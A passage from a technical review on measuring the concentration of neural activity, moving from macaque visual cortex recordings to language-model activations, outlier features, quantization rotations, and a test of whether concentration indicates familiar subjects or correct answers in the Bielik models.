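Rolls and Tovee concluded from the 0.65 that the representation is rather distributed, meaning that a typical neuron responds to many images, to different degrees. For comparison, $a$ is 0.75 if a neuron's rates are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and 0.5 if they follow an exponential distribution, with many low rates and few high ones.

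Faces alone and scenes alone both give a higher $a$ than the full set. These neurons generally fire faster for faces, so mixing the two groups makes the rates more unequal. The value of $a$ therefore depends on both the neuron and the set of images.

Judged by firing rates, the neurons were about equally selective among faces and among scenes, with nearly identical values of $a$. But Rolls and Tovee also calculated how much information a neuron's firing carried about which image the monkey was seeing. The average was 0.39 bits for a set of 20 faces and 0.07 bits for a set of 20 scenes, a more than fivefold difference.

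Subtracting the spontaneous rate halves $a$ for the full set. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second for three images and at 60 for a fourth, so $a$ is 0.75. If its spontaneous rate is 20, the subtracted values are 0, 0, 0 and 40, and $a$ falls to 0.25. Rolls and Tovee put more weight on the unsubtracted version because in models of memory the whole firing rate reaches the next neuron. Some images also pushed firing below the spontaneous rate, and they had to count those responses as zero in the subtracted version.

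### Many neurons or many images

Kurtosis entered brain research through a theory of vision in Field's *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994). Field contrasted two ways to represent natural scenes efficiently. A compact code uses as few cells as possible, just as principal component analysis summarizes data using a few directions of greatest variation. A sparse distributed code keeps all its cells, and each is equally likely to respond over the whole range of images, but few respond to any one image. Most responses are therefore near zero and a few are large, which gives the distribution of responses a high kurtosis. Using 55 natural scenes, Field found that kurtosis was highest when the model cells were tuned about as broadly as cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

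Kurtosis and $a$ can each measure two kinds of sparseness. **Population sparseness** describes how unevenly many neurons respond to one image, and **lifetime sparseness** describes how unevenly one neuron responds to many images. The formulas are the same, but in a table with one row per image and one column per neuron, population sparseness is calculated from a row and lifetime sparseness from a column. The entries in this invented example are spikes per second.

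| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D | $a$ across neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.43 |
| Image 2 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.43 |
| Image 3 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.43 |
| $a$ across images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

If the same few neurons respond equally to every image, each image produces concentrated activity, but no neuron distinguishes one image from another. Swapping the roles of neurons and images gives the opposite case, in which each neuron responds mainly to one image, but that image is the same for all of them.

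Willmore and Tolhurst showed in 2001 that this also happens in biologically inspired models of vision. Across the several codes they compared, three measures of population sparseness, including kurtosis and Treves–Rolls sparseness, agreed closely, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with them. Codes built from Gabor-like filters, which respond to edges and stripes, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness, although researchers had often assumed that both were high. Principal components, the method behind Field's compact codes, had the highest population sparseness, probably because the first few components carry most of the variation in natural images and so dominate the response to nearly every image, as neuron A does in the table.

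### When the two averages agree

The distinction could not arise in Treves and Rolls's theory, because they drew every neuron's rate in every memory independently from the same distribution, so rows and columns have the same statistics. Such a system is called ergodic, a term from physics.

Franco, Rolls and colleagues (2007), in *Neuronal selectivity, population sparseness, and ergodicity in the inferior temporal visual cortex*, found the same agreement in recordings. For 29 neurons and 20 images, $a$ averaged 0.77 both for single neurons across the images and for single images across the neurons. Only the averages matched, because individual neurons had differently shaped distributions of firing rates. Franco and colleagues took this match as a sign that the neurons were tuned independently of one another.

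Part of the match follows from arithmetic, however, because they first rescaled every neuron to the same mean rate. Let $r_{ij}$ be the response of neuron $j$ to image $i$ after dividing by that neuron's mean. Each neuron's mean is now 1, so its $1/a$ is simply its mean squared response. If the average response of the population is also the same for every image, the same holds for each image, and

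$$\operatorname{mean}_j\!\left(\frac1{a_j}\right)=\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\!\left(r_{ij}^2\right)=\operatorname{mean}_i\!\left(\frac1{a_i}\right).$$

The averages of $1/a$ must then agree whether or not the neurons are independent. The low correlation between the response profiles of pairs of neurons is better evidence for independence. Franco and colleagues found that it averaged only 0.049.

A much larger experiment reached the opposite conclusion about ergodicity. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, recorded the responses of 674 neurons to 806 images. They kept every neuron they could record stably, regardless of how it responded. The table gives their medians for four measures, all of which rise with concentration.

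| Measure | One neuron, many images | Many neurons, one image | Many neurons, each divided by its mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis minus 3, centred | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
| $1-a$, with a small correction for sample size | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Entropy index | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| About 1 minus mean rate over highest rate | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

By all four measures, responses are more concentrated across neurons than across images. Dividing by the mean rate removes about three quarters of this gap in $1-a$, but only a fifth of it in kurtosis. Someone who used only $a$ might therefore have called the rescaled data nearly ergodic.

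Lehky and colleagues sorted responses into bins by firing rate and based their entropy index on the entropy of the resulting histogram, which differs from activation entropy. All responses fall into one bin when all units are equally active, and nearly all do when only one unit is active. Histogram entropy is therefore low in both cases, whereas activation entropy is at its maximum in the first and 0 in the second. The breadth-of-tuning index that Rolls and Tovee describe from earlier work is closer to activation entropy. It is the entropy of the images' shares of a neuron's total response, scaled so that 1 means equal responses to all images. Most face-responsive neurons scored between 0.8 and 1.

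Lehky and colleagues then looked for which neurons caused the high population kurtosis. Removing the most selective 10% of neurons had little effect, but removing the 10% whose firing rates varied over the widest range lowered it sharply. When each neuron's rates were divided by their standard deviation instead of their mean, population kurtosis fell below the single-neuron value. Most of the concentration therefore came from a minority of neurons whose rates varied over a wider range than the rest.

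### The same neurons for every image

If, for every image, 99 neurons fire at 10 spikes per second and one fires at 100, the population scores as highly concentrated. These rates have the same proportions as vector A, which has one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 1. Lehky and colleagues used this example to explain why they rescaled their data, since the concentration, though real, is unrelated to what the animal is seeing.

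Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, proposed a way to test whether different images activate different neurons. Their pseudosparseness index is the correlation between all neurons' responses to one image and their responses to another, averaged over all pairs of images. It is near 0 if each image activates a different random set of neurons and 1 if the pattern is always the same. In a simulation, they produced both extremes with exactly the same kurtosis.

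In recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex, the index ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. In one monkey's primary visual cortex, the neurons' average responses to striped gratings and to natural images correlated at 0.987. This is consistent with the low correlations that Franco and colleagues found between neurons across images, because those correlations ignore how fast each neuron fires on average. Average firing rates heavily affect correlations between images across neurons.

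When pseudosparseness is high, neurons may still distinguish images through small departures from a common pattern, but population sparseness mostly reflects the common pattern. In Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno's model, this pattern comes largely from differences in spontaneous firing between neurons.

### Neurons that electrodes miss

Concentration depends on rare large responses, which a small sample is likely to miss. When Lehky and colleagues drew random subsets of their data, kurtosis rose with the number of neurons or images, and faster with neurons. Sample size can therefore reverse a conclusion. In the recordings from primary visual cortex that Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno reanalysed, the median kurtosis for natural images was about 3.0 above the Gaussian value with 66 neurons, but 0.6 below it with samples of ten. With equal numbers of neurons, the difference largely disappeared.

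Experimenters also tend to find neurons by noticing that they fire. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (2008) reports that half of the recorded cells did not change their firing significantly in response to any sound tested. Leaving out such cells makes the population look more evenly active than it is. Rolls and Tovee chose neurons because they responded to faces, which is reasonable for studying faces but cannot show how active the whole area is.

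Recording more cells has not settled how concentrated activity in the visual cortex is. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) recorded a large, dense population of cells at once in awake monkeys. Only about 0.5 percent of cells responded to a given natural image above half the maximal response, far fewer than earlier single-neuron recordings had suggested. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), however, describes visual cortical neurons as distributed rather than strongly sparse. The two papers conflict less than their wording suggests, because much of the 2026 paper's evidence concerns lifetime sparseness, and the 2018 paper's count of strongly responding cells leaves out weak responses.

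### From firing rates to network activations

Researchers already use both versions of the measure on artificial networks. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning in brain area MSTd* (2024) applies a rescaled $1-a$ to model units, both across units and across stimuli. The paper describes the across-units version as the proportion of units active for a stimulus, although the index rises as fewer units are active. It is therefore worth checking the formula to see whether a higher reported value means sparser activity.

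A reliability indicator has to be a population measure, because a monitor checks one question at a time. The evidence that individual units become more selective during training is about lifetime sparseness, and Willmore and Tolhurst's result means that we cannot use it to predict whether a population measure will rise or fall. We cannot base a prediction on the macaque recordings either, because the animals only had to keep their eyes on a spot and gave no right or wrong answers about the images to compare with the sparseness measurements.

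No neurons are missed in an artificial network, because software can read every coordinate of a layer, including those that never respond. The population value for one token is therefore exact. The choice of inputs still affects averages over a dataset and anything computed across inputs, just as Rolls and Tovee got different values when they combined faces and scenes.

Firing rates also have a natural zero, when the neuron is silent, whereas coordinates of the residual stream can be negative. The Gaussian reference value of $a$, 0.637, is for absolute values. Setting negative values to zero instead, as a simple model neuron does, halves both the mean and the mean square, so $a$ falls to 0.318. Since firing rates are never negative, the face neurons' value of 0.65 is close to 0.637 only by coincidence. Values of $a$ from the brain therefore don't show what value would be normal in a language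 model.

Researchers can apply the pseudosparseness test directly to a network by correlating the absolute activations at one layer for many pairs of unrelated prompts. A correlation near 1 would mean that the same coordinates dominate regardless of the prompt, and that a high kurtosis is mostly a fixed property of the layer. Small differences between prompts might still be informative, but they would be changes on top of a large constant. Researchers can also use Lehky and colleagues' remedy, which divides each unit's activity by its own typical size. This rescaling changed Lehky and colleagues' results so much that a study of a network has to report whether and how it rescaled the units.

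## Normalization, outliers and the choice of coordinates

Rescaling the recorded activity of the macaque neurons changed how concentrated it looked. Processing choices can also change the measured concentration of a language model's activations without changing the model. The usual choices are whether to divide a vector by its length, whether to subtract its mean, whether to use absolute or squared values, and whether to read the vector before or after a normalization layer.

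### Length, gains, mean and squares

Rescaling a whole vector leaves all eight measures unchanged, so neither dividing it by its length nor applying RMSNorm without learned gains affects them. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) describes RMSNorm without gains as projecting every vector onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$. The gains do change the measures, as in the earlier example with gains of 4, 1, 1 and 1.

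This matters most for the last hidden state. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to extract activations, returns the last layer's vectors after the final normalization but the other layers' vectors before normalization. A jump in a measure at the last layer may therefore come from the gains of the final normalization rather than the layer's computation.

Subtracting the mean matters when the activations share an offset. If hidden units have Gaussian values with standard deviation 1 around a mean of $m$, their uncentred kurtosis is

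$$\frac{m^4+6m^2+3}{(m^2+1)^2},$$

which is 3 for $m=0$, 2.5 for $m=1$ and 1.72 for $m=2$. The centred kurtosis is 3 in all three cases. He and colleagues, who measured the residual stream, found that centring made no qualitative difference.

The choice between absolute and squared values affects entropy in particular. For vector A, with one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 1, the vector effective rank is 0.20 when computed from energy shares and 0.88 when computed from shares of the total absolute value.

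One table in the appendix of Jin and colleagues appears to use a different definition of effective rank from the one in their text. For questions preceded by a stray word, it lists an average Top-5% energy of 0.760 and an average effective rank of 0.599. But if 5 percent of a vector's coordinates hold 76 percent of its energy, $e^H/d$ is at most 0.18, the value when energy is spread evenly within the top 5 percent and evenly within the rest. If Top-5% energy varies between vectors but averages 0.76, the average effective rank still can't exceed about 0.30. A value of 0.599 would be possible if effective rank were calculated as entropy divided by its maximum, or from shares of absolute values instead of energy. The table can still show which prompts are more concentrated, but its effective ranks aren't comparable with the Gaussian value of 0.482.

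### The average absolute activation measures magnitude

Jin and colleagues also report the average absolute activation, $\tfrac1d\sum_i|h_i|$, and treat a low value as a sign of concentration. Because this average depends on the vector's scale, they compare it only within one model, layer and token position, where they expect the vectors to have similar lengths.

This average equals the root mean square times $\sqrt a$, so similar lengths may not be enough. It measures concentration only when the root mean square is exactly the same for every input, and it then ranks inputs in the same order as Treves–Rolls sparseness.

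Replacing a related sentence with the stray word lowered the sum of absolute values in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 5,067 to 3,689. This means $a$ fell by 47 percent if the vectors kept the same length, and by less if the stray word also made them shorter. Top-5% energy rose from 0.572 to 0.760, so the vectors became more concentrated, but the drop in the sum alone doesn't show by how much.

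On the DeepMath problems, the average absolute activation in the same model's last layer had a correlation of −0.38 with difficulty, compared with 0.27 for Top-5% energy and −0.14 for effective rank. Average absolute activation looks like the best of the three indicators, but part of its advantage may come from harder problems producing shorter vectors. Dividing each vector by its root mean square before taking the average would show whether it does.

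Jin and colleagues' proof about training concerns the same average, and its main equation shows how length enters. They write the change in a hidden vector as

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -(\text{gradient terms}) - \lambda h + (\text{a residual}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. For the early phase they assume only that the gradient terms and the residual stay below fixed bounds, so the one term certain to lower the average is $-\lambda h$. Acting alone, that term multiplies every coordinate by $e^{-\lambda t}$. All the energy shares stay constant while the average falls.

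### Massive activations

In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream can have values far larger than all the others. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that there are typically fewer than ten of these massive activations. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that they are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical value in the layer and can stay nearly constant whatever the input.

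*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that, in models of different sizes and families, massive activations arise within one particular layer, where the affected values grow several hundredfold. The residual stream then carries these values forward, since later layers only add to it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen et al., 2026) traced the jump to a single input coordinate of one MLP block. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the block's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its output matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation.

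Massive activations are important to a model's performance but carry little information about its input. Earlier work reviewed in *Hidden Dynamics* found that setting them to zero can make a model fail, whereas replacing them with their average values can preserve its performance. They act as a fixed bias, partly by making later tokens attend to the token that has them.

A single such coordinate can determine a concentration measure. Suppose 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one coordinate is larger.

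| Size of the largest coordinate | Its energy share | Kurtosis | Vector effective rank | Treves–Rolls $a$ | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 3.3 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 2,062 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 4,063 | 0.0003 | 0.006 | 0.20 |

When the largest coordinate has a size of 1,000, the other 4,095 share 0.4 percent of the energy. If half of those fell to zero and the other half took on their energy, kurtosis would barely change. A 1 percent rise in the largest coordinate would change it about 40,000 times as much. The same is true of IPR. Entropy would be slightly more sensitive to this redistribution, changing by about 5 percent. The Gini index would be the most sensitive because it weights coordinates by rank.

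When an outlier is fixed, kurtosis can also end up measuring the magnitude of the other coordinates. If the largest coordinate stays at 100 and all the others rise from 1 to 1.2, kurtosis falls from 2,062 to 1,621 because the outlier makes up a smaller share of the total, even though the pattern among the others is unchanged. So if a study finds lower kurtosis for easy questions, the reason may be only that easy questions produce larger activations in the other coordinates.

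How much this affects a given study depends on which tokens it measures. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations are concentrated at a single token position, so a measurement at the last token of a prompt may contain none, while an average over all tokens will include them. Milder outliers are more widespread. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that at a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded a threshold of 6 somewhere in a large batch of text. The table above suggests that a single coordinate only ten times the usual size distorts the measures little, but that the effects of dozens add up.

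### Clipping the largest values

To limit the effect of outliers, Brzezinka winsorizes the activations, lowering the largest 1 percent to the 0.99 quantile. In an MLP block with 8,000 hidden units, this changes 80 values per token, although only a handful are massive.

Brzezinka then tested how much the results depend on the quantile, using the smallest Bielik model and an earlier list of 41 famous and 41 invented athletes. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer for each setting.

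| Clipping quantile | IPR | Activation entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.899 | 0.910 |
| 0.99 | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| 0.999 | 0.836 | 0.890 |
| 1.0 (no clipping) | 0.889 | 0.905 |

At every setting, even without clipping, at least one layer separates the two groups well, so outliers did not create the result. But the chosen quantile is the most favourable of the four for both measures, so the headline figures are somewhat optimistic. With about 40 athletes per group, a difference like the one between 0.910 and 0.944 could be due to chance.

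The best layer also changes with the clipping quantile, and scores at individual layers vary much more than the maximum over layers. At layer 22, entropy scored 0.946 in the main experiment, but 0.509 with clipping at the 0.95 quantile, 0.782 at 0.999 and 0.731 without clipping. A detector that used the published layer but clipped at 0.95 would therefore perform at about chance.

A possible explanation is that much of the signal at layer 22 comes from units that are large but not extreme. Clipping at 0.95 flattens the top 5 percent of units, which would remove such a signal, while leaving the extremes in place would obscure it. Other layers still reached 0.910 at the 0.95 setting, so this can't be true of the whole network. Brzezinka swept the setting on only this one model, so 0.99 may not be the best choice for the larger ones.

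### Kurtosis as a warning sign in training and compression

Engineers already use kurtosis as an indicator of a different kind of failure, the loss of information in quantization. Quantization saves memory and time by storing a network's numbers with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 levels. If these cover a range from −100 to 100, each level is 12.5 wide, and activations of 1, 5 and 12 become the same number. *Outlier Smoothing with Closed-Form Rotations for W4A4 Large Language Model Quantization* (2025) describes this as a collapse of states that were distinguishable at full precision.

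There is a clear mechanism by which concentration causes damage in quantization, unlike with wrong answers, and some results fit it well. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, changed the training procedure to prevent outliers. Their model had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, against 1,818.56 for a standard one. After 4-bit quantization, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for a model trained with the usual optimizer, Adam. A study by He and colleagues found a similar result with a 125-million-parameter model. Storing weights and activations in 8 bits raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.0 to 63.4 with a standard design, but only from 14.71 to 14.87 with a design that limits outliers.

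When the differences are smaller, kurtosis predicts much less. *Beyond Outliers* trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers and found that neither kurtosis nor the ratio of the largest to the mean value predicted how well the models performed after quantization. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with the newer optimizer Muon lost less accuracy than those fine-tuned with Adam on six of eight benchmarks, although their activation kurtosis was slightly higher on one of those six. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) tracked the kurtosis of a model's weights during training. It rose from 1.2 to 27.9 in the first two phases, then fell in the third, when the 4-bit version of the model broke down.

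Kurtosis can also be an early sign of trouble during training. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), a study of training with 8-bit numbers, compared a failed run with a successful one. In the failed run, kurtosis was abnormal long before the training loss diverged. A single pair of runs can't show how often abnormal kurtosis would be a false alarm.

If kurtosis only partly predicts a failure that outliers directly cause, there is little reason, without separate evidence, to expect it to predict wrong answers. Normal kurtosis values also differ greatly between models, so a threshold chosen on one model would be useless on another. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports kurtosis below 10 for several architectures with linear attention, a substitute for standard attention that needs less compute, and spikes above 30 in Qwen2.5.

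### Rotating the residual stream

Rotation, the most common fix for outliers in quantization, raises a more basic problem for concentration measures. A rotation, or more generally an orthogonal matrix, expresses a vector in new perpendicular axes and preserves its length. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) used rotations to remove outliers from language models without changing the models' outputs. For a rotation matrix $R$, the method works as follows.

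1. Fold the gains of each RMSNorm into the matrices that read its output, so that the normalization only divides by the vector's size.
2. Replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $RW$. This includes the table of token vectors.
3. Replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^\top$. This includes the output matrix.

The stream now holds $Rh$ wherever it held $h$. Since $Rh$ has the same norm as $h$, normalization divides by the same number. The next matrix computes $WR^\top Rh$, which equals $Wh$ because $R^\top R$ is the identity. Every attention weight, MLP hidden unit and output probability is therefore unchanged, apart from rounding.

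The concentration of the stream can change completely. The vectors (10, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) looked like opposites, but the rotation

$$R=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns the first into the second. Kurtosis falls from 4 to 1, the Gini index falls from 0.75 to 0, and $a$ rises from 0.25 to 1. QuaRot uses larger matrices of this type, with some signs flipped at random. After rotation and 4-bit quantization, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 99 percent of its performance on tasks without examples.

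Elhage and colleagues had earlier used a rotation to test whether the individual coordinates of the residual stream have any special role. In theory they shouldn't, since every component reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix that could use any axes. A vector pointing in a random direction has coordinates that behave like independent Gaussian numbers, and so does a sum of such vectors, so if the axes were arbitrary, the average kurtosis should be about 3. The researchers found much higher values. After a random rotation of the same activations, kurtosis was almost exactly 3, and when they rotated the weights to match, the model's loss changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

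So the model has a **privileged basis**, meaning that some axes are special, even though its design doesn't require one. Elhage and colleagues point out that a kurtosis of 3 would not have proved that the model lacked one, because features could have Gaussian values along special axes.

### Why training prefers certain axes

Normalization seemed a likely cause of the outliers, because LayerNorm treats coordinates separately. But when Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has one gain for the whole vector and is unaffected by rotation, the outliers were at least as strong. He and colleagues tried several normalization layers and found the highest kurtosis with the one that has no gains. Removing the normalization layers, with other changes to keep training stable, greatly reduced outliers.

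Adam is now the main suspected cause. It scales each parameter's update by that parameter's own recent gradients. Rotating the parameters, training, and rotating back gives the same model as ordinary training under plain gradient descent, but a different one under Adam, as the follow-up post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains. *S2D* (2026) cites experiments in which Adam raised excess kurtosis above 100, while gradient descent kept it much lower. Park and colleagues got near-zero kurtosis partly by replacing Adam with Muon.

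Elhage and colleagues also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used. When each layer had its own rotation, the tails nearly vanished. The models performed equally well in both cases, so a transformer doesn't need outlier coordinates.

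This is compatible with the finding that deleting massive activations can break a model. Deleting a coordinate removes everything the model stores in that direction, whereas rotation spreads the same content over thousands of coordinates, and the layers can still use it. The model needs the direction, but whether it lines up with an axis depends on the training procedure.

### What rotation means for validity

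All eight measures fail the test of equivalent networks when applied to the residual stream, because rotating it changes their values. This includes the last hidden state, which Jin and colleagues mainly studied. The vector's length, matrix entropy and a linear probe whose weights are rotated the same way all pass.

An indicator can fail this test and still work on a particular model. Training with Adam places some content along the axes, and how much of it an input activates might well vary with the input's difficulty. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Top-5% energy is 0.57 to 0.76, far above the 0.28 expected for a Gaussian, so there is plenty of alignment that could vary. But a correlation found this way holds only for one set of stored weights. It needs checking again for any model trained with a different optimizer, and it would largely disappear if an engineer rotated the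 weights to save memory.

To test how far a result depends on the axes, one can multiply all the saved last hidden states by the same random rotation and recompute the measures. Top-5% energy should fall to roughly 0.28 for every prompt. The average absolute activation should become about 0.80 times the root mean square, so any remaining correlation with difficulty must come almost entirely from the vector's length.

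### The hidden units of the MLP

Defenders of concentration measures have a good reply for MLP activations, where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Rotating the units before applying this function therefore changes the result. For example, ReLU sets negative values to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). In general, no adjustment of the surrounding weights can correct for this difference. The architecture therefore makes the units a preferred basis, and, as shown above, rotating the residual stream doesn't affect their values.

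The post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* argues that such functions encourage a network to give each feature its own unit, but that the network can't do this when it has more important features than units. This would explain why single units often respond to several unrelated concepts.

There is still some freedom left, because one can rescale units even where one can't rotate them. Most current models, including Bielik, use a gated MLP, which computes

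$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors unit by unit. Multiply one row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by 10 and divide the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by 10. The output $y$ is unchanged, but that unit's product, the value in square brackets, is ten times as large. If two units both had a product of 3, they now have 30 and 3, and kurtosis rises from 1 to 1.96. *SmoothRot* (2025) exploits this freedom, together with a rotation, to bring values above 1,000 below 0.5 before quantization. (Rotating the products takes an extra operation each time the model runs, as in QuaRot, because the unit-by-unit multiplication prevents the earlier matrices from absorbing the rotation.)

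The gate output $\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)$ can't be rescaled this way. Multiplying a row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ by 10 changes the shape of the unit's response as well as its size, because for the usual smooth functions $\sigma(10z)$ is not $10\,\sigma(z)$. With ReLU the two are equal, so one can rescale the hidden values in an older network with ReLU units.

Brzezinka recorded the gate output, which is the output of the activation function. Of the values inside a gated MLP, this is the best choice for a concentration measure, because neither rotating the residual stream nor rescaling units affects it. However, it leaves out $W_{\text{up}}x$, and a unit with a large gate output contributes nothing if its value in $W_{\text{up}}x$ is zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* notes that researchers have not agreed on which component to measure, so two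 papers on "MLP activations" may be about different vectors.

Multiplying the absolute value of each unit's product by the length of its column in $W_{\text{down}}$ would give a measure that neither rescaling nor rotation changes. This measure is the length of the vector that the unit adds to the residual stream.

This removes one reason for thinking that concentration in MLP units couldn't indicate reliability, though it doesn't show that it does. It also makes Brzezinka's measurements better justified than measurements of the residual stream.

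### Comparing a reading with a reference

Even a well-defined measure needs a reference before a reading can be called high. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) measured two concentration statistics at several depths of one fine-tuned transformer.

| Layer | Kurtosis | Top-1% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 9 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 41 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 73 | 0.37 |
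| 10 | 135 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 271 | 0.55 |
| Pooler (output stage) | 73 | 0.53 |

A kurtosis of 73 is typical at layer 4 but five times the typical value at layer 1. The last row also shows that kurtosis does not determine the share of energy held by the top 1 percent. The pooler has the same kurtosis as layer 4, but its top 1 percent holds 53 percent of the energy, compared with 37 percent at layer 4.

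The simplest remedy is a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a new prompt's value and the mean for a set of ordinary prompts. The mean and standard deviation are computed separately for each layer and token position. This requires no labels, so the indicator still takes little effort to set up, and it puts layers and models on a common scale. For kurtosis it is better to take logarithms first, since a few extreme prompts can otherwise dominate the standard deviation.

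Converting an indicator to a z-score at a single layer can't improve it, because the ranking of prompts stays the same and so does the AUROC. The z-score also doesn't show whether a high value is good or bad, and it depends on the reference prompts. If they are all short questions, a long question may get an extreme z-score simply because it is long.

Standardizing each coordinate before computing the measure has a larger effect. Dividing every coordinate by its typical size on the reference prompts, much as Lehky and colleagues did with neurons, removes constant outliers and cancels RMSNorm gains and unit rescaling. It does not cancel rotation, but this can be done by describing each vector by its components along the reference vectors' principal axes, the directions in which they vary most, because those axes rotate with the data. This requires at least as many reference vectors as coordinates,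 and preferably many more.

The Gaussian values are a fixed baseline that requires no reference prompts. Top-1% energy is 0.085 for Gaussian numbers, 1.8 times that for the embeddings in the table, and 6.5 times that at layer 11. But a large ratio shows only that a layer's coordinates are far from random, which may be true for every input. For example, an ordinary prompt at layer 11 has a kurtosis about 90 times the Gaussian value but a z-score near zero.

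## Familiar subjects versus correct answers

Brzezinka measured concentration in the MLP's gate outputs, the values least affected by how the network is stored, so the Bielik study is a fair test of what concentration can indicate. Brzezinka used the same models to test whether concentration distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar subjects, and whether it distinguishes right from wrong answers.

### Famous, obscure and invented names

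The four Polish models have 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka compiled 42 well-known names, 42 obscure but real names and 42 invented names for each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), which makes 504 prompts per model. Each prompt asked for one sentence on who the person was or what the place was.

Brzezinka read the activations at the last token of the prompt, several tokens after the name and before any answer. Activations at the name itself separated the groups slightly better, but a rare string of letters can produce unusual activations simply because it is rare, so using the later position is more cautious.

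The table gives the results for athletes. The AUROCs are for the better of IPR and activation entropy at its best layer.

| Model | Known vs invented | Known vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Known athletes answered fully correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 of 42 |

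The values in the first two columns are far above the roughly 0.70 that picking the best layer can produce by chance. The comparison of known with obscure athletes is the stronger evidence because all its names are real, so the models can't be reacting to odd-looking invented ones. Results for the other three kinds of subject were similar, from 0.946 to 1.000.

Concentration distinguishes obscure athletes from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, which suggests that it reflects the form of the name as well as familiarity. If only familiarity mattered, the two groups should be nearly indistinguishable, because the models have almost no information about either, although they may have a little about some of the obscure athletes. The effect of name form matters little for deciding when to look something up, since both kinds of name need looking up, but it does mean that users can't determine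 from a concentration reading whether a person exists.

### Wrong answers about famous athletes

The last column of the table rises steeply while the first stays near its ceiling. The smallest model separates famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, yet it didn't get all its answers right for any famous athlete. Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete and had another language model grade them. Under a more lenient rubric, the number of athletes with five acceptable answers rose from 6 to 33 across the four models, so the trend doesn't depend on strict grading. However, famous and invented athletes are easy to tell apart, so near-perfect separation doesn't show that familiarity stops growing with model size.

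The more direct test compares right and wrong answers among the famous athletes only. Under the lenient rubric, the 11-billion-parameter model gave five acceptable answers for 33 athletes and at least one unacceptable answer for 9. Concentration separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the first answer token.

With groups of 9 and 33, an indicator unrelated to correctness has an AUROC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The best of some fifty layers could easily reach 0.681 by chance, and the best layer here was layer 1, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt. Across the eight combinations of model and grading threshold with at least eight athletes in each group, concentration had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.78 at its best layer, which ranged from layer 0 to layer 48.

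Brzezinka calls this a mostly negative result but adds that nobody has ruled out a signal. With 42 athletes, a real but modest effect could go unnoticed, though it would be too weak to justify trusting a particular answer.

### What semantic entropy adds

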